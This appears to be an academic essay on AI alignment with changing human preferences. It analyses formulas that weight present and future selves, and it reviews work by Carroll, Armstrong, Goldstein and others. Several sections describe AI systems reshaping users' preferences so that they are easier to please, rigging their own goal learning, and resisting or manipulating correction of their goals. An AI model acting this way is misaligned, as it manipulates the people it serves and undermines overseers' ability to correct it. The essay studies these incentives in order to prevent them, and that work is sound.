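If the present self would concede a weight of a = 0.2 and the later self demands b = 0.7, the later self's weight λ is 0.4. The definition is circular but still gives a single answer, so circularity alone does not defeat the idea. The extreme cases are more of a problem. If the later self demands complete control (b = 1), it gets it even when the present self would concede only 1%. If the present self concedes nothing (a = 0) and the later self demands less than complete control, λ is 0. If the young nobleman concedes nothing and the older man demands complete control, every value of λ satisfies the equation.

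Designers would therefore have to set limits that neither self could remove. In a 2021 blog post, Pettigrew argues that because present decisions affect people's future selves, people must give those selves some weight, but may give their present values somewhat more. He leaves the exact amounts open. He also notes that the present self eventually hands over the power to decide, which suggests that the future self's minimum weight should depend on what she can still change. The later dieter can cancel her Friday refusals, so her assistant can give her little weight when it plans this week's dinner. She cannot undo liposuction, so she needs a larger say before the assistant books it.

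## Preventing the AI from shaping the preferences it will serve

An assistant that plans the dieter's meals and talks to her every day will affect what she comes to want. If her future preferences count towards its goal, it also has a reason to change them, because it scores better when she is easier to please.

Suppose the assistant can leave her tastes alone or spend a year reshaping them until she loves whichever ready meals are easiest to deliver. By her present preferences, leaving her alone scores 0.7 and reshaping her scores 0.4. If the assistant leaves her alone, she will rate the result 0.6 next year, and if it reshapes her, she will rate the result 1.0. The averaging formula gives

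leave alone = 0.7(1 − λ) + 0.6λ = 0.7 − 0.1λ

reshape = 0.4(1 − λ) + 1.0λ = 0.4 + 0.6λ

Reshaping her preferences scores best when the future share λ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The assistant has no hidden goal and correctly predicts that she will be delighted, so better forecasting would not protect her.

One remedy is to judge both options by the preferences she would have had next year without interference. Suppose that, by those preferences, leaving her alone scores 0.6 and reshaping her scores 0.3. Reshaping then has a combined score of 0.4 − 0.1λ, which is 0.3 less than leaving her alone for any λ. The assistant could still change her tastes, but it could no longer raise its score by changing the standard she judges by. Armstrong's 2018 condition that her values develop without undue influence from the AI has the same purpose.

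### A model of changing rewards

Most methods for aligning AI assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI's actions change the state of the world and a single reward function scores each step. The extended model includes the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The person can therefore score the same step differently before and after θ changes. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, someone must decide which of those functions count.

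In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently prefers not to see them, even in a future where he has become a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want to see them always. Suppose each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step. Showing him the theories loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later step, so the AI has a reason to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

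Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's long-run average score after the change would be higher than any they could reach without it, an AI scored in this way will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose each of the dieter's days scores 0.6 if the assistant leaves her alone. Reshaping her takes 30 unpleasant days that score 0.2 each, after which every day scores 1.0. An assistant that plans less than 60 days ahead will leave her alone, but one that plans further ahead will reshape her.

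Planning over shorter periods can also do harm. Clickbait briefly raises a user's satisfaction, then makes them distrust the recommendations. An AI that considers only the next step will keep choosing clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will foresee the distrust.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should judge the AI's actions, and find a flaw in each.

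| Notion | Preferences that judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | The same, and earlier preferences have no say |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | The AI may lock them in or make the later person miserable |
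| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI cannot help the person improve on them, and may still change the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | The AI plans badly and may still change the person |
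| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and the AI may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | The AI can often do nothing |

The averaging formula is close to initial reward at λ = 0 and to final reward at λ = 1, so intermediate values of λ carry some of the risks of both. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles standard RLHF, because the ratings come after the answer. They think this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

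Initial reward judges the AI by the preferences a person had when the AI learned them, so the AI gains nothing by trying to change that standard. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist at that point, the AI will keep him one, and if he somehow recovers, it will convert him back. Retraining the AI later may not help, because by then Bob will still be asking for the same things.

If the future preferences in the averaging formula are those the person would have had without interference, the future part of the formula works like natural shifts reward. It then ignores the preferences the person actually ends up with. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy, and he does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him, but once he was a poet he would hate it. Without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so an AI that serves those preferences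 will push him into poetry and keep him there. It changes what he wants as a side effect of giving him what he wanted, and it ignores his misery.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, gives all of these selves a veto. The AI may adopt a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected score of the policy by R_θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by R_θ, for every reachable θ

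Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it cannot improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. This rules out reshaping the dieter, because that scores 0.4 under her present preferences and leaving her alone scores 0.7. It allows influence that every self would welcome, such as lessons that a student values both before and after them. In Bob's case, though, only inaction passes.

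The rule also gets stricter as AI becomes more persuasive, because a more persuasive assistant could turn the dieter into more kinds of people, each of whom could veto a choice of dinner. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is sensible for a system that recommends conspiracy theories but much less helpful for a grocery assistant, since almost any choice will disappoint some possible version of the dieter.

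Carroll and colleagues also show that the rewards alone do not determine which influence is acceptable. They keep Bob's rewards the same but change the story, and in some versions the influence seems desirable. For example, most people would object much less if the AI were introducing him to difficult music that he came to love. The model cannot directly represent this difference, because its reward functions score what happens in the world and leave out meta-preferences about how the person changes.

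### Indifference to a change of goal

In 2015, Armstrong examined a related incentive in an agent that is still learning its values. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can ask a person which is right, and it already predicts the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths and have an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking.

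A rational agent that knew what it was going to learn would already believe it. Armstrong therefore proposed a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics", under which the agent's actions cannot shift the probability it expects to give any set of values. But an agent can satisfy this rule and still avoid the truth. Suppose it can make three of one product and one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it starts. If it stays undecided about its values, it will make the easier product and score 1.5. If it learns that the *harder* product is the right one, it will make one of those and score 1. It therefore avoids learning this, even though cake and death remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong strengthened the rule to cover this case:

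E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h) for every utility function u, fact h and action a

He did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

His alternative was to make the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When it switches from utility function u to v, its designers adjust the new goal so that it neither gains nor loses by switching:

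new goal = v − (expected v if the switch happens) + (expected u if the switch is blocked)

The switching signal passes through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives the last term a definite meaning. Suppose u represents the dieter's present preferences and v those she will have next year. The expected value of v cancels out whatever v turns out to be, so reshaping her is worth 0.4, its score by her present preferences, while leaving her alone is worth 0.7. After the switch, the last two terms are constants, so the assistant serves v.

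Indifference doesn't require anyone to understand u or v in detail. Its serious drawback is that, until the switch, the assistant gives the dieter's future preferences no weight, as if λ were 0. Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. Unless the dieter already cares about next year's meals, the assistant would spend next year's food budget on a slightly better dinner tonight.

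An indifferent assistant also has no reason to *avoid* changing her preferences. It would nudge her tastes if that made today's orders slightly easier to fill, because her later preferences don't affect its score. It has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its goal either. Armstrong notes that an AI indifferent to its off switch might dismantle the switch for raw materials, and that an indifferent agent might create other agents that cannot update their goals.

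### Judging by what would have happened

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue. At the door it gives wristbands to people it thinks are old enough to drink, and later it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses a point if it asks for ID and another if a person catches it making a mistake, but only 1% of customers are checked. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband and serving them all drinks.

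Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by replacing "has a wristband" in the reward with "would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID". The robot's actions cannot change whether that is true of a customer, so it serves only the customers it believes are adults. The default policy of checking everyone only defines the reward. The robot never has to follow it, and doing so would annoy the customers and score badly. For the dieter's assistant, a default policy might be to order what is on her list and say nothing else, and u_future would be the preferences she would have had under that policy.

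This method needs a suitable default policy, and it also removes some of the person's control over what the AI serves. Suppose the dieter talks to the assistant about nutrition and changes her mind for good reasons. The assistant will still serve the preferences she would have had without the conversation. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore offer a second method that uses real events the AI cannot affect. In the bar, the drinks reward counts only for customers whom a person has randomly selected for an ID check. The robot gains a point for serving an adult in that group and loses one for serving a minor. It cannot choose who is in the group, so it does best by judging everybody's age as accurately as it can.

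### Rigging and influencing the learning process

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two standards for an AI that learns its goal while acting on it. A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI's actions cannot change the goal it expects to learn, averaged over possible outcomes. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the AI can discover but not change.

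One example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor depending on which parent they ask for advice. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

| What the child knows | Kind of process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
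| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice of parent can change the answer but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

An agent with a riggable process may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. The child will still ask her, because becoming a banker would then score 9, while becoming a doctor would score only 1. But losing the point makes the child worse off by either standard, since it reduces the score for a banker from 10 to 9 and for a doctor from 1 to 0.

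Unriggable processes can fail too. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to making its own side lose. White and black are equally likely to be the favoured side whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The AI still changes its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, if the dieter is equally likely to choose either of two meal plans, an assistant could toss a coin instead of asking her, which would take the decision away from her without changing the odds.

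Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is also true in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. The post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that processes that are unriggable but influenceable are unstable, and usually become riggable when the AI gets extra information. For example, the second case in the table becomes riggable if the child overhears that the mother favours banking.

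The stricter standard is therefore the one to aim for, but it restricts which future preferences an AI can serve. The assistant cannot change what the dieter wants today or what she would have wanted under a default policy, but by talking to her it can change what she will actually want next year. An uninfluenceable assistant therefore cannot use her predicted future preferences directly in the average. Designers can recover some of this loss by building good influence into the default policy, such as giving her accurate evidence whenever she asks for it. She could then learn from the assistant, and the resulting change in her preferences would count in the average.

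### Averaging as a way to accept correction

People may also need to change an AI's goal because they chose it badly. An AI that lets them is called corrigible. In a draft for the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes making an AI corrigible by applying Pettigrew's weighted average of present and future utilities to the AI's own goals.

In his example, an AI values each paperclip at 1 and has made 500. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. If it lets people give it a new goal, it will make 500 staples instead and value each of them at 10. By its present goal, keeping that goal scores 1,000 and switching scores 500, so an ordinary AI resists the change. With equal weights on the present and future goals, keeping the goal still scores 1,000, but switching scores (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, so the AI accepts the change.

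Goldstein states two conditions for this to work. The AI must trust people to give it the goal they promised, and the new goal must be "sweeter", meaning it assigns more value to similar work. The second condition is also the proposal's weakness. In the example, the AI resists correction if the new goal assigns each staple a value below 3. If the value is above 3, the AI has a reason to manipulate people into correcting it, or to rewrite its own goal. The value must be exactly 3 to avoid both problems. The dieter's assistant has the same incentive when it expects a score of 1.0 for reshaping her.

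One of Goldstein's solutions is to reduce the weight on sweeter goals, as Pettigrew does for future selves with extreme values. If X is what the new goal assigns to the 500 staples, the AI is indifferent when

λ = 500/(X − 500)

At 10 points per staple, the future share must be 1/9, and at 100 points it must be 1/99. These weights remove the incentive only while the AI's forecasts stay the same. If the AI finds a way to make 600 staples instead of 500, a future share of 1/9 gives switching a score of about 1,111 and the AI will seek correction again, so designers would have to keep adjusting the weight. Goldstein thinks his approach is more general than indifference methods designed for shutdown, but this advantage is smaller than it looks because Armstrong's 2015 formula already covers a switch between any two utility functions.

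Goldstein's other solution is to penalise effort. The AI would count future goals only when judging actions that take little computation, and would judge all other actions by its present goal alone. People who wanted to correct the AI could make accepting the change easy, while a long campaign of manipulation would take too much effort to qualify. Goldstein admits that an AI could still use many small nudges, and that several low-effort actions can add up to a high-effort plan. He suggests combining the two penalties to make such nudges unattractive. The effort limit is likely to weaken as AI improves, since a system that understands people well may need very little computation to find a sentence that changes their preferences.

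### Whether there is a neutral baseline

Several of these remedies compare the person with who they would have been without the AI's interference. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. Even asking about a preference can change it, as the two descriptions of liposuction did. The dieter's assistant influences her whether it refuses bacon, orders it or asks her which she would like.

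The choice of comparison can change what the assistant does. Suppose that without the assistant she would use a shopping app whose advertisements promoted the same ready meals, and that by next year she would rate the reshaped life 0.95 and the other 0.6. With λ at 0.5, reshaping her preferences scores 0.675 and leaving them alone scores 0.65. The assistant would then be free to reshape her preferences because the advertisements would have changed them in much the same way.

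Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and propose limiting how much. They measure influence as the gap between a person's expected preferences with the AI and their expected preferences under a baseline policy. Each day's gap must stay below a limit δ, and the gaps over the whole period must add up to no more than a budget B. The baseline depends on the setting, and might be minimal intervention for many systems but a human tutor for an educational one.

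Suppose the dieter would rate a Friday without bacon 50 after a year with the assistant, 20 after a year without it, and 60 after a year with a human dietitian. If the limit on the assistant's influence is 20 points, it forbids the assistant when the baseline is no assistant, a gap of 30, but allows it when the baseline is the dietitian, a gap of 10.

The measure is also technically flawed because it compares only *expected* preferences. If the baseline gives a rating of 50, and the assistant is equally likely to turn her into someone who gives 0 or someone who gives 100, the expected rating is still 50 and the measured influence is zero. The chess-playing AI exploited the same kind of flaw. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of every course that a person's preferences could take. Kanwal and Tran also intend the daily limit to control how fast preferences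 change, but it caps only the size of the gap from the baseline, so the assistant could use the whole allowance in one day.

They add four other constraints. The AI should not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, or make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. The person should endorse the result afterwards, and when the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. The constraint on factual beliefs would stop the assistant from praising ready meals with false claims about nutrition. Endorsement alone is much weaker protection, since a committed cult member would also endorse the result. The assistant could also reduce the dieter's inner conflict by persuading her to stop caring about her health. These constraints therefore depend on the influence budget, which depends on the baseline.

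*Constructive Alignment* is a workshop paper without an experiment, and it leaves the choice of baseline, distance measure and limits to others. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing path involves serious harm, such as addiction or discrimination. A system designed to help someone stop gambling, for example, should change what they want. Carroll and colleagues, whose own definitions rely on an inaction policy, say that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define.

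The objection is strong against any claim that a baseline shows what a person would naturally want. It is much weaker against the remedies themselves, because a baseline can remove the incentive to manipulate without being neutral, as long as the AI cannot change it. In the wristband example, checking everyone's ID was a poor way to decide whom to admit, but it still gave the robot no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Neutrality still matters because a bad baseline will make the AI serve bad preferences, such as those the advertiser would have produced.

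A fixed baseline is also hard to check, because after a user has spent a year with the assistant, nobody can observe what she would have preferred without it. A company could withhold the assistant from a random group of customers and compare how their preferences change with those of customers who use it. This would show the average effect on people like her, but it would miss any influence that reached the comparison group through friends who used the assistant.

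Designers could also let the dieter choose the baseline. She might ask the assistant to influence her no more than a good dietitian would, or to stick to her shopping list and answer questions. Her choice would itself be a present preference. If the designers recorded it at the start, the assistant could not alter it later. If she wanted to revise it after a year, the designers would have to decide how far to trust a request that the assistant might have encouraged.

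## Whether a safe procedure stays safe when future preferences are added

Even if designers stop an AI from influencing the preferences it will serve, counting a person's future preferences could still lead it to do something that the person now regards as terrible. Armstrong thought this unlikely. In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that if a utility function built from present preferences avoids disaster, one built from the average of present and reasonable future preferences will too. He offered no proof, and the claim is not always true, but it holds under conditions that designers could check.

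### What counts as a disaster

Armstrong's adequacy criterion in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* rules out disaster by the person's current values and, as its second part, protects the influence of strong values. It does not specify how bad an outcome has to be. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that judgements about disaster needed more work, and that many of them could not quite be captured within his system. One simple way to make the first part precise is to choose a floor c and count an outcome x as a disaster if

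u_present(x) < c

Designers could instead use a future self's utility function, or an outside standard that none of the person's selves has to accept, such as a moral theory or other people's interests.

These definitions can disagree about the same outcome. Kaj Sotala, commenting on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (Armstrong, 2019), gave the example of *Brave New World*, where people are mostly happy, but only because society suppresses individuality and promotes superficial pleasures. Many people today would call that future a disaster, although its inhabitants would not. Sotala doubted that it should be called one. He thought that life there would not be worse than death for someone who had absorbed its values, and that people might suffer earlier, if they had to adapt against their will.

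An outcome can also satisfy a person's present preferences and be a disaster only by his later ones, as when Carroll and colleagues' reluctant poet gets what he originally wanted and hates it. If a man stays cruel all his life, an AI could satisfy his preferences at every stage and still do things that are terrible by an outside standard. Armstrong does not claim that his procedure prevents this, and in his 2019 agenda he accepts that an evil person's utility function will be evil.

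Armstrong judges by present preferences because future ones could be almost anything. He told the Future of Life Institute that enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, and that other possible future versions of him are saints. To decide which of them to listen to, he needs criteria that come at least partly from his current values. This is a good reason not to let future selves alone decide what counts as a disaster, but it doesn't ensure that a later self will find life tolerable.

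A floor on total utility can also allow the loss of a single value. Suppose friendship makes up a quarter of what someone cares about. An AI that gave them everything except friends would score 0.75 by their present preferences and pass a floor of 0.7. Armstrong made a similar point in a discussion of his 2019 work, saying that people would be appalled by much shorter lives or a totalitarian takeover, even if gains elsewhere made up for the loss. The second part of his criterion guards against this, and designers could strengthen it by giving each strongly held value its own floor.

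### How averaging can overturn a safe choice

A small example is enough to test Armstrong's claim. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, assume all the selves use a common scale, and count an option as a disaster if its present utility is below 0.7 (the exact cut-off does not matter). The devout man who will lose his faith can keep his observances (option A) or leave his religious community now for a career his later self will love (option D).

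| Option | Present self | Future self | Average, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep his observances | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D: leave the community | 0.6 | 1 | **0.8** |

An AI that considers only the man's present preferences chooses A, which is safe, but one that gives equal weight to his present and later selves chooses D, which is a disaster. His change of mind need not involve manipulation, since he could lose his faith through years of honest reading. Using a smooth minimum instead of equal weights would not help, because his later self does worse under A than his present self.

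The AI will avoid disaster if λ is small enough. Let P be the option that the present self likes best, and suppose P beats every disaster by at least m in present utility. In the worst case, the future self gives P a utility of 0 and some disaster D a utility of 1, so

average for P ≥ (1 − λ) × u_present(P)

average for D ≤ (1 − λ) × u_present(D) + λ

P is certain to beat D if (1 − λ) × m is greater than λ, which means

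λ < m / (1 + m)

In the devout man's case, m is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the AI is safe if λ is below about 0.29. The bound holds for any number of future selves, because their combined utility also stays between 0 and 1. But it gives little protection when none of the present self's options is very good. If the best option scores 0.75 and the worst disaster to worry about scores 0.65, λ has to stay below about 0.09. Because m cannot be more than 1, the bound never allows λ to reach one half, so a designer who wants to give present and future preferences equal weight needs another reason to think the result will be safe.

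That reason could be that the present and future selves agree about many things. If no disaster beats P by more than d in future utility, the limit on λ rises to m / (m + d). Suppose the man's later self would like leaving the community only 0.2 more than staying. If m is still 0.4, the AI is safe for any λ below two thirds. How much the selves disagree about the disasters therefore matters as much as the future share.

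Armstrong gave the Future of Life Institute a reason to think the exact weights would not matter much. He considered someone torn between total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of welfare, and average utilitarianism, which seeks the highest welfare per person. A powerful AI maximising a 50–50 mix of the two would build a very different world from one maximising a 45–55 mix, and each world would score very badly under the other mix. But the person is not exactly 50–50, and would regard the two worlds as about equally good. So if one mix avoids disaster, the other should too.

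This is convincing when the person has no firm view about the weights, but not in the case of the devout man. At λ = 0.28, keeping his observances scores 0.72 and leaving scores 0.712. At λ = 0.29, the scores are 0.71 and 0.716. The combined scores barely change, but the AI switches options. He is not indifferent between the two lives, since the switch lowers the utility of the AI's choice by his present preferences from 1 to 0.6.

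### When adding a future self is safe

If there is one future self, and its favourite option, F, is safe by present preferences, then the average also leads to a safe choice. F scores at least 0.7 by present preferences, and every disaster scores less. No disaster scores higher than F by future preferences, because F is the future self's favourite. F therefore has a higher average than every disaster for any λ below 1. The AI may prefer another option to F, but that option cannot be a disaster.

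Suppose the devout man has another option, to keep his observances while training for the new career in the evenings, and that his later self would like this best. If his present self gives it 0.75, the AI will not take him out of his community for any λ below 1.

Armstrong's claim is therefore correct for a single future self whose preferences would be safe to follow on their own. He may have meant this by a "reasonable" future, but his 2018 conditions for reasonable futures concern how preferences develop, such as without undue influence from the AI. They do not require that acting on the resulting preferences would be acceptable today. Preferences can meet these conditions and still include something that the person's earlier self would find unbearable.

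The proof also requires the future utility function to stay the same whatever the AI does. If different options would produce different future selves, each happy with its own situation, no single favourite F would beat every disaster, and the AI could again gain by changing the person.

Within those limits, designers can use the result to test a procedure. They can set λ to 1 in a simulation, so that the AI follows only the future preferences, and check whether the option it ranks highest passes the present floor. If it does, every smaller λ is also safe. If it doesn't, they can test the largest λ they intend to use. Ties aside, increasing λ never raises the present utility of the chosen option, so if 0.4 is safe, 0.3 and 0.1 are too. The test covers only the options listed, so an AI that later finds new ones would have to repeat it.

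### Harmless selves and a harmful compromise

Applying this test to each future self separately is not enough when there are several. Suppose the devout man is equally likely to become a sailor or a scientist after losing his faith. He can keep all his observances (A), keep most of them and learn to sail (B), keep most of them and study science (C), or leave his community for a coastal university where he can do both (D).

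| Option | Present self | Sailor | Scientist | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep all observances | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B: learn to sail | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| C: study science | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| D: leave for the university | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.73** |

The present self would choose A, the sailor B and the scientist C. All three options are safe because each scores at least 0.7 by present preferences. D has the highest average score, even though it is the only disastrous option and none of the three would choose it.

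Averaging the two future selves' preferences causes this. Their average utility is 0.8 for D and only 0.5 for B or C, so together they act like one future self whose favourite option is a disaster. If they split the future share equally, D wins whenever λ is above one third. Designers should therefore test each future separately and also test the combined future preferences, which would reveal the problem here.

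The AI might also avoid D by waiting. If it could keep the man's options open until he became a sailor or a scientist, and then help him with B or C, the plan would score 0.7 for the present self and 1 for whichever future self appeared, which beats D for every value of λ. As with the choice between a boat and a kitchen, this works only if waiting loses little value and the AI keeps the two futures separate.

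New options can make the outcome worse. Without the university, equal weights would lead to B or C, and the man would be safe. If a more capable AI discovers D, a procedure that has always worked well can stop doing so, even though the man's preferences and the weights haven't changed.

### A safe option that everyone accepts, or a floor

Designers can rule out such failures if all the selves agree about one safe option. Suppose the man could keep nearly all his observances, join a local sailing club and take evening classes in science. The present self scores this option, S, at 0.75, and each of the others scores it at 0.85. Every self ranks S above D, so S has a higher weighted average than D whatever the weights are. S is nobody's favourite, and the AI may eventually choose something else, but D cannot win as long as S is available.

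In general, the AI is safe if every self ranks the same safe option above every disaster. The present self always does, because a disaster is defined as an option it rates below all the safe ones. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the future selves. They need not share the man's faith, but they must not prefer any life he now considers disastrous to that safe option.

The alternative is to impose a floor, so that the AI maximises the average only among options whose present utility is at least 0.7. In the first example, the floor leaves only A. In the second, it rules out D, and B and C tie for first. A floor uses only the present utility function, so it works even if the designers cannot compare the strength of present and future preferences. They would need a fallback if every option is below the floor, perhaps choosing the option with the highest present utility.

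The floor must also account for gambles. A gamble with an 80% chance of a present utility of 1 and a 20% chance of 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.84. It would pass a floor of 0.7 on expected utility despite the 20% chance of ending far below it, so the designers should instead limit the probability that present utility falls below 0.7. A maximising AI also tends to pick options it has overrated. If its estimates can be wrong by 0.05, an intended floor of 0.7 needs to be set at 0.75.

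The main drawback of a floor is that it can prevent moral learning. Suppose a racist father rates sending his children to a mixed school 0.5 and an all-white one 1. If every reasonable future version of him would be glad to have chosen the mixed school, the average will favour it when λ is high enough, but a floor of 0.7 rules it out. A reader of an earlier Armstrong post raised the same objection to giving present values a veto, writing that the profoundly racist would keep their racism and the AI would burden people with their own "childish foolishness".

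Another reader compared someone who rejects their future values because of where they lead with an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for Black people because women might be next. The reader argued that people should judge the reasons for each step, because a conclusion can seem absurd to someone simply because they don't yet know enough. This is right when the objection comes from a false belief, since the AI can correct the father's beliefs before it applies the floor. If he objects to the mixed school mainly because he wrongly thinks it is dangerous, his corrected rating might be 0.75, and the school would pass. But if he still objects when he knows all the facts, the floor protects his prejudice.

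Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that some moral learning can continue under a fixed utility function. A person can want to support whatever political system turns out to make people flourish, and then change which system they support as they see more evidence. A floor allows this, because that wish is part of their present preferences. But he admitted that this leaves out much of what people, himself included, mean by moral improvement.

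Keswani and colleagues argue that alignment should allow for legitimate changes in people's moral views. A fixed floor applies whether or not a change is legitimate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on humanity's chances of a very good future, lists early lock-in among the obstacles that could stop later generations from achieving one. A floor is a small-scale lock-in for one person, and a higher floor locks in more. A floor of 0.7 keeps the devout man in his community, while a floor of 0.5 would let him leave and would also let the father choose the mixed school. The lower floor would still exclude anything either man now considers much worse.

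No single threshold will suit everyone, as the two men's cases show. Most people would want an AI to respect the first man's objection more than the second's, although both men give the option they reject a similar score. That distinction comes from an outside standard, and anyone who refuses to use one has to accept protection for both men or for neither.

### What happens when the AI repeats the average

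A small future share protects the present self only if the AI applies it once. Suppose that the AI averages a person's preferences with those of a future self, then treats the result as the new starting point and averages that with a still later self:

U_n = (1 − λ) × U_(n−1) + λ × f_n

Here U_0 is the original utility function, f_n is the utility function of the nth future self, and U_n is the result after n rounds. After n rounds, the original preferences have a weight of (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1, that weight is 90% after one round, 73% after three, 48% after seven and 12% after twenty.

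In the devout man's case, the AI was certain to avoid disaster as long as his later selves had less than 29% of the weight. At λ = 0.1, their combined weight passes that limit in the fourth round. Keeping it below the limit for twenty rounds would require a λ of less than about 0.017. An AI that updated its goal every year could therefore seem very cautious at each update and still lose its guarantee of avoiding disaster within four years.

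*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) is a story about where repeated improvement could lead. The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic towards other people. The second becomes a perfect altruist towards humans and starts to care more about animals. The third gives all sentient creatures equal concern. The fourth finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to all living things. The fifth cannot draw a clear line between living and non-living things, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. The sixth sees beauty in everything and values it all. The seventh is troubled that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve what is left in stasis.

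Nobody manipulates any of these Armstrongs. Each becomes what the previous one wanted to be and would probably approve the next step, so a rule that required only the latest self's consent would allow the whole sequence. Armstrong gave the seventh version's values no credit for having developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. He wanted his initial values to dominate in any large conflict.

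Some readers thought the story unfair. One pointed out that a person who became wiser at each step would notice bad reasoning, such as the fifth Armstrong's circular decision to value whatever is worthwhile. That criticism is fair, but Armstrong offered the sequence only as an illustration and invited another reader to substitute their own example. The arithmetic is the same when the steps are sensible, so twenty sensible changes would dilute the original preferences just as much.

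Yudkowsky, whose proposal the story attacks, imagined showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what not to do, and the AI asking which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibits it. His readers disagreed. One blamed the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values, while another thought that the last step was plainly wrong and that the earlier ones had reasons behind them. If people cannot agree on where the story goes wrong even after reading the ending, a rule that examines one step at a time is unlikely to stop the sequence.

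One remedy is to go back to the original preferences in every round:

U_n = (1 − λ) × U_0 + λ × f_n

The original then keeps 90% of the weight however many rounds there are. Armstrong suggested a similar idea to the Future of Life Institute, that a person should want what they, their idealised self and that self's own idealised self would all think good. This is stricter than the formula because each of them has to approve. It would have stopped the seventh Armstrong, but it can also leave an AI with no option that they all approve. In the devout man's first example, neither option scores 0.7 for both selves.

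The reader who worried about racists suggested limiting the number of steps between a person and their improved self to two or three, and letting the person change the limit later. Whether that is safe depends on the size of each step. After three steps, the original preferences still have 73% of the weight if λ is 0.1, but only 12.5% if λ is 0.5.

All these remedies have drawbacks. A reader pointed out that children might see growing up as a problem if they knew they would come to care more about work and less about play, and might try to prevent it. If an AI returned to someone's childhood preferences in every round, it would still be giving them 90% of the weight when the person was 50. Returning to the start is a good rule for an AI that is looking many steps ahead in a single calculation, because nobody has lived through the steps. It is harder to justify when the person has lived through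 them and, on reflection, thinks the old preferences were mistaken.

Armstrong also proposed detecting the problem by running the process from many different sets of values and counting the endpoints. If ten trillion starting points led to a thousand endpoints, he would conclude that the process was flawed, because it would be determining the result more than people's values were. A reader objected that even a good process might have far fewer endpoints than starting points. Repeated averaging can make endpoints converge for no good reason. If two people disagree completely but the AI assigns them the same twenty later selves, their final ratings of any option will differ by at most 0.12.

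### Whether shared fears are enough

Armstrong had several reasons for expecting his procedure to avoid terrible outcomes, including that people's fears are part of their preferences. In his 2019 agenda, he considers an AI that combines a person's narrow preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth, and somehow concludes that it should kill everyone. The person's strong preference against killing everyone also enters the calculation and pushes the result away from that conclusion.

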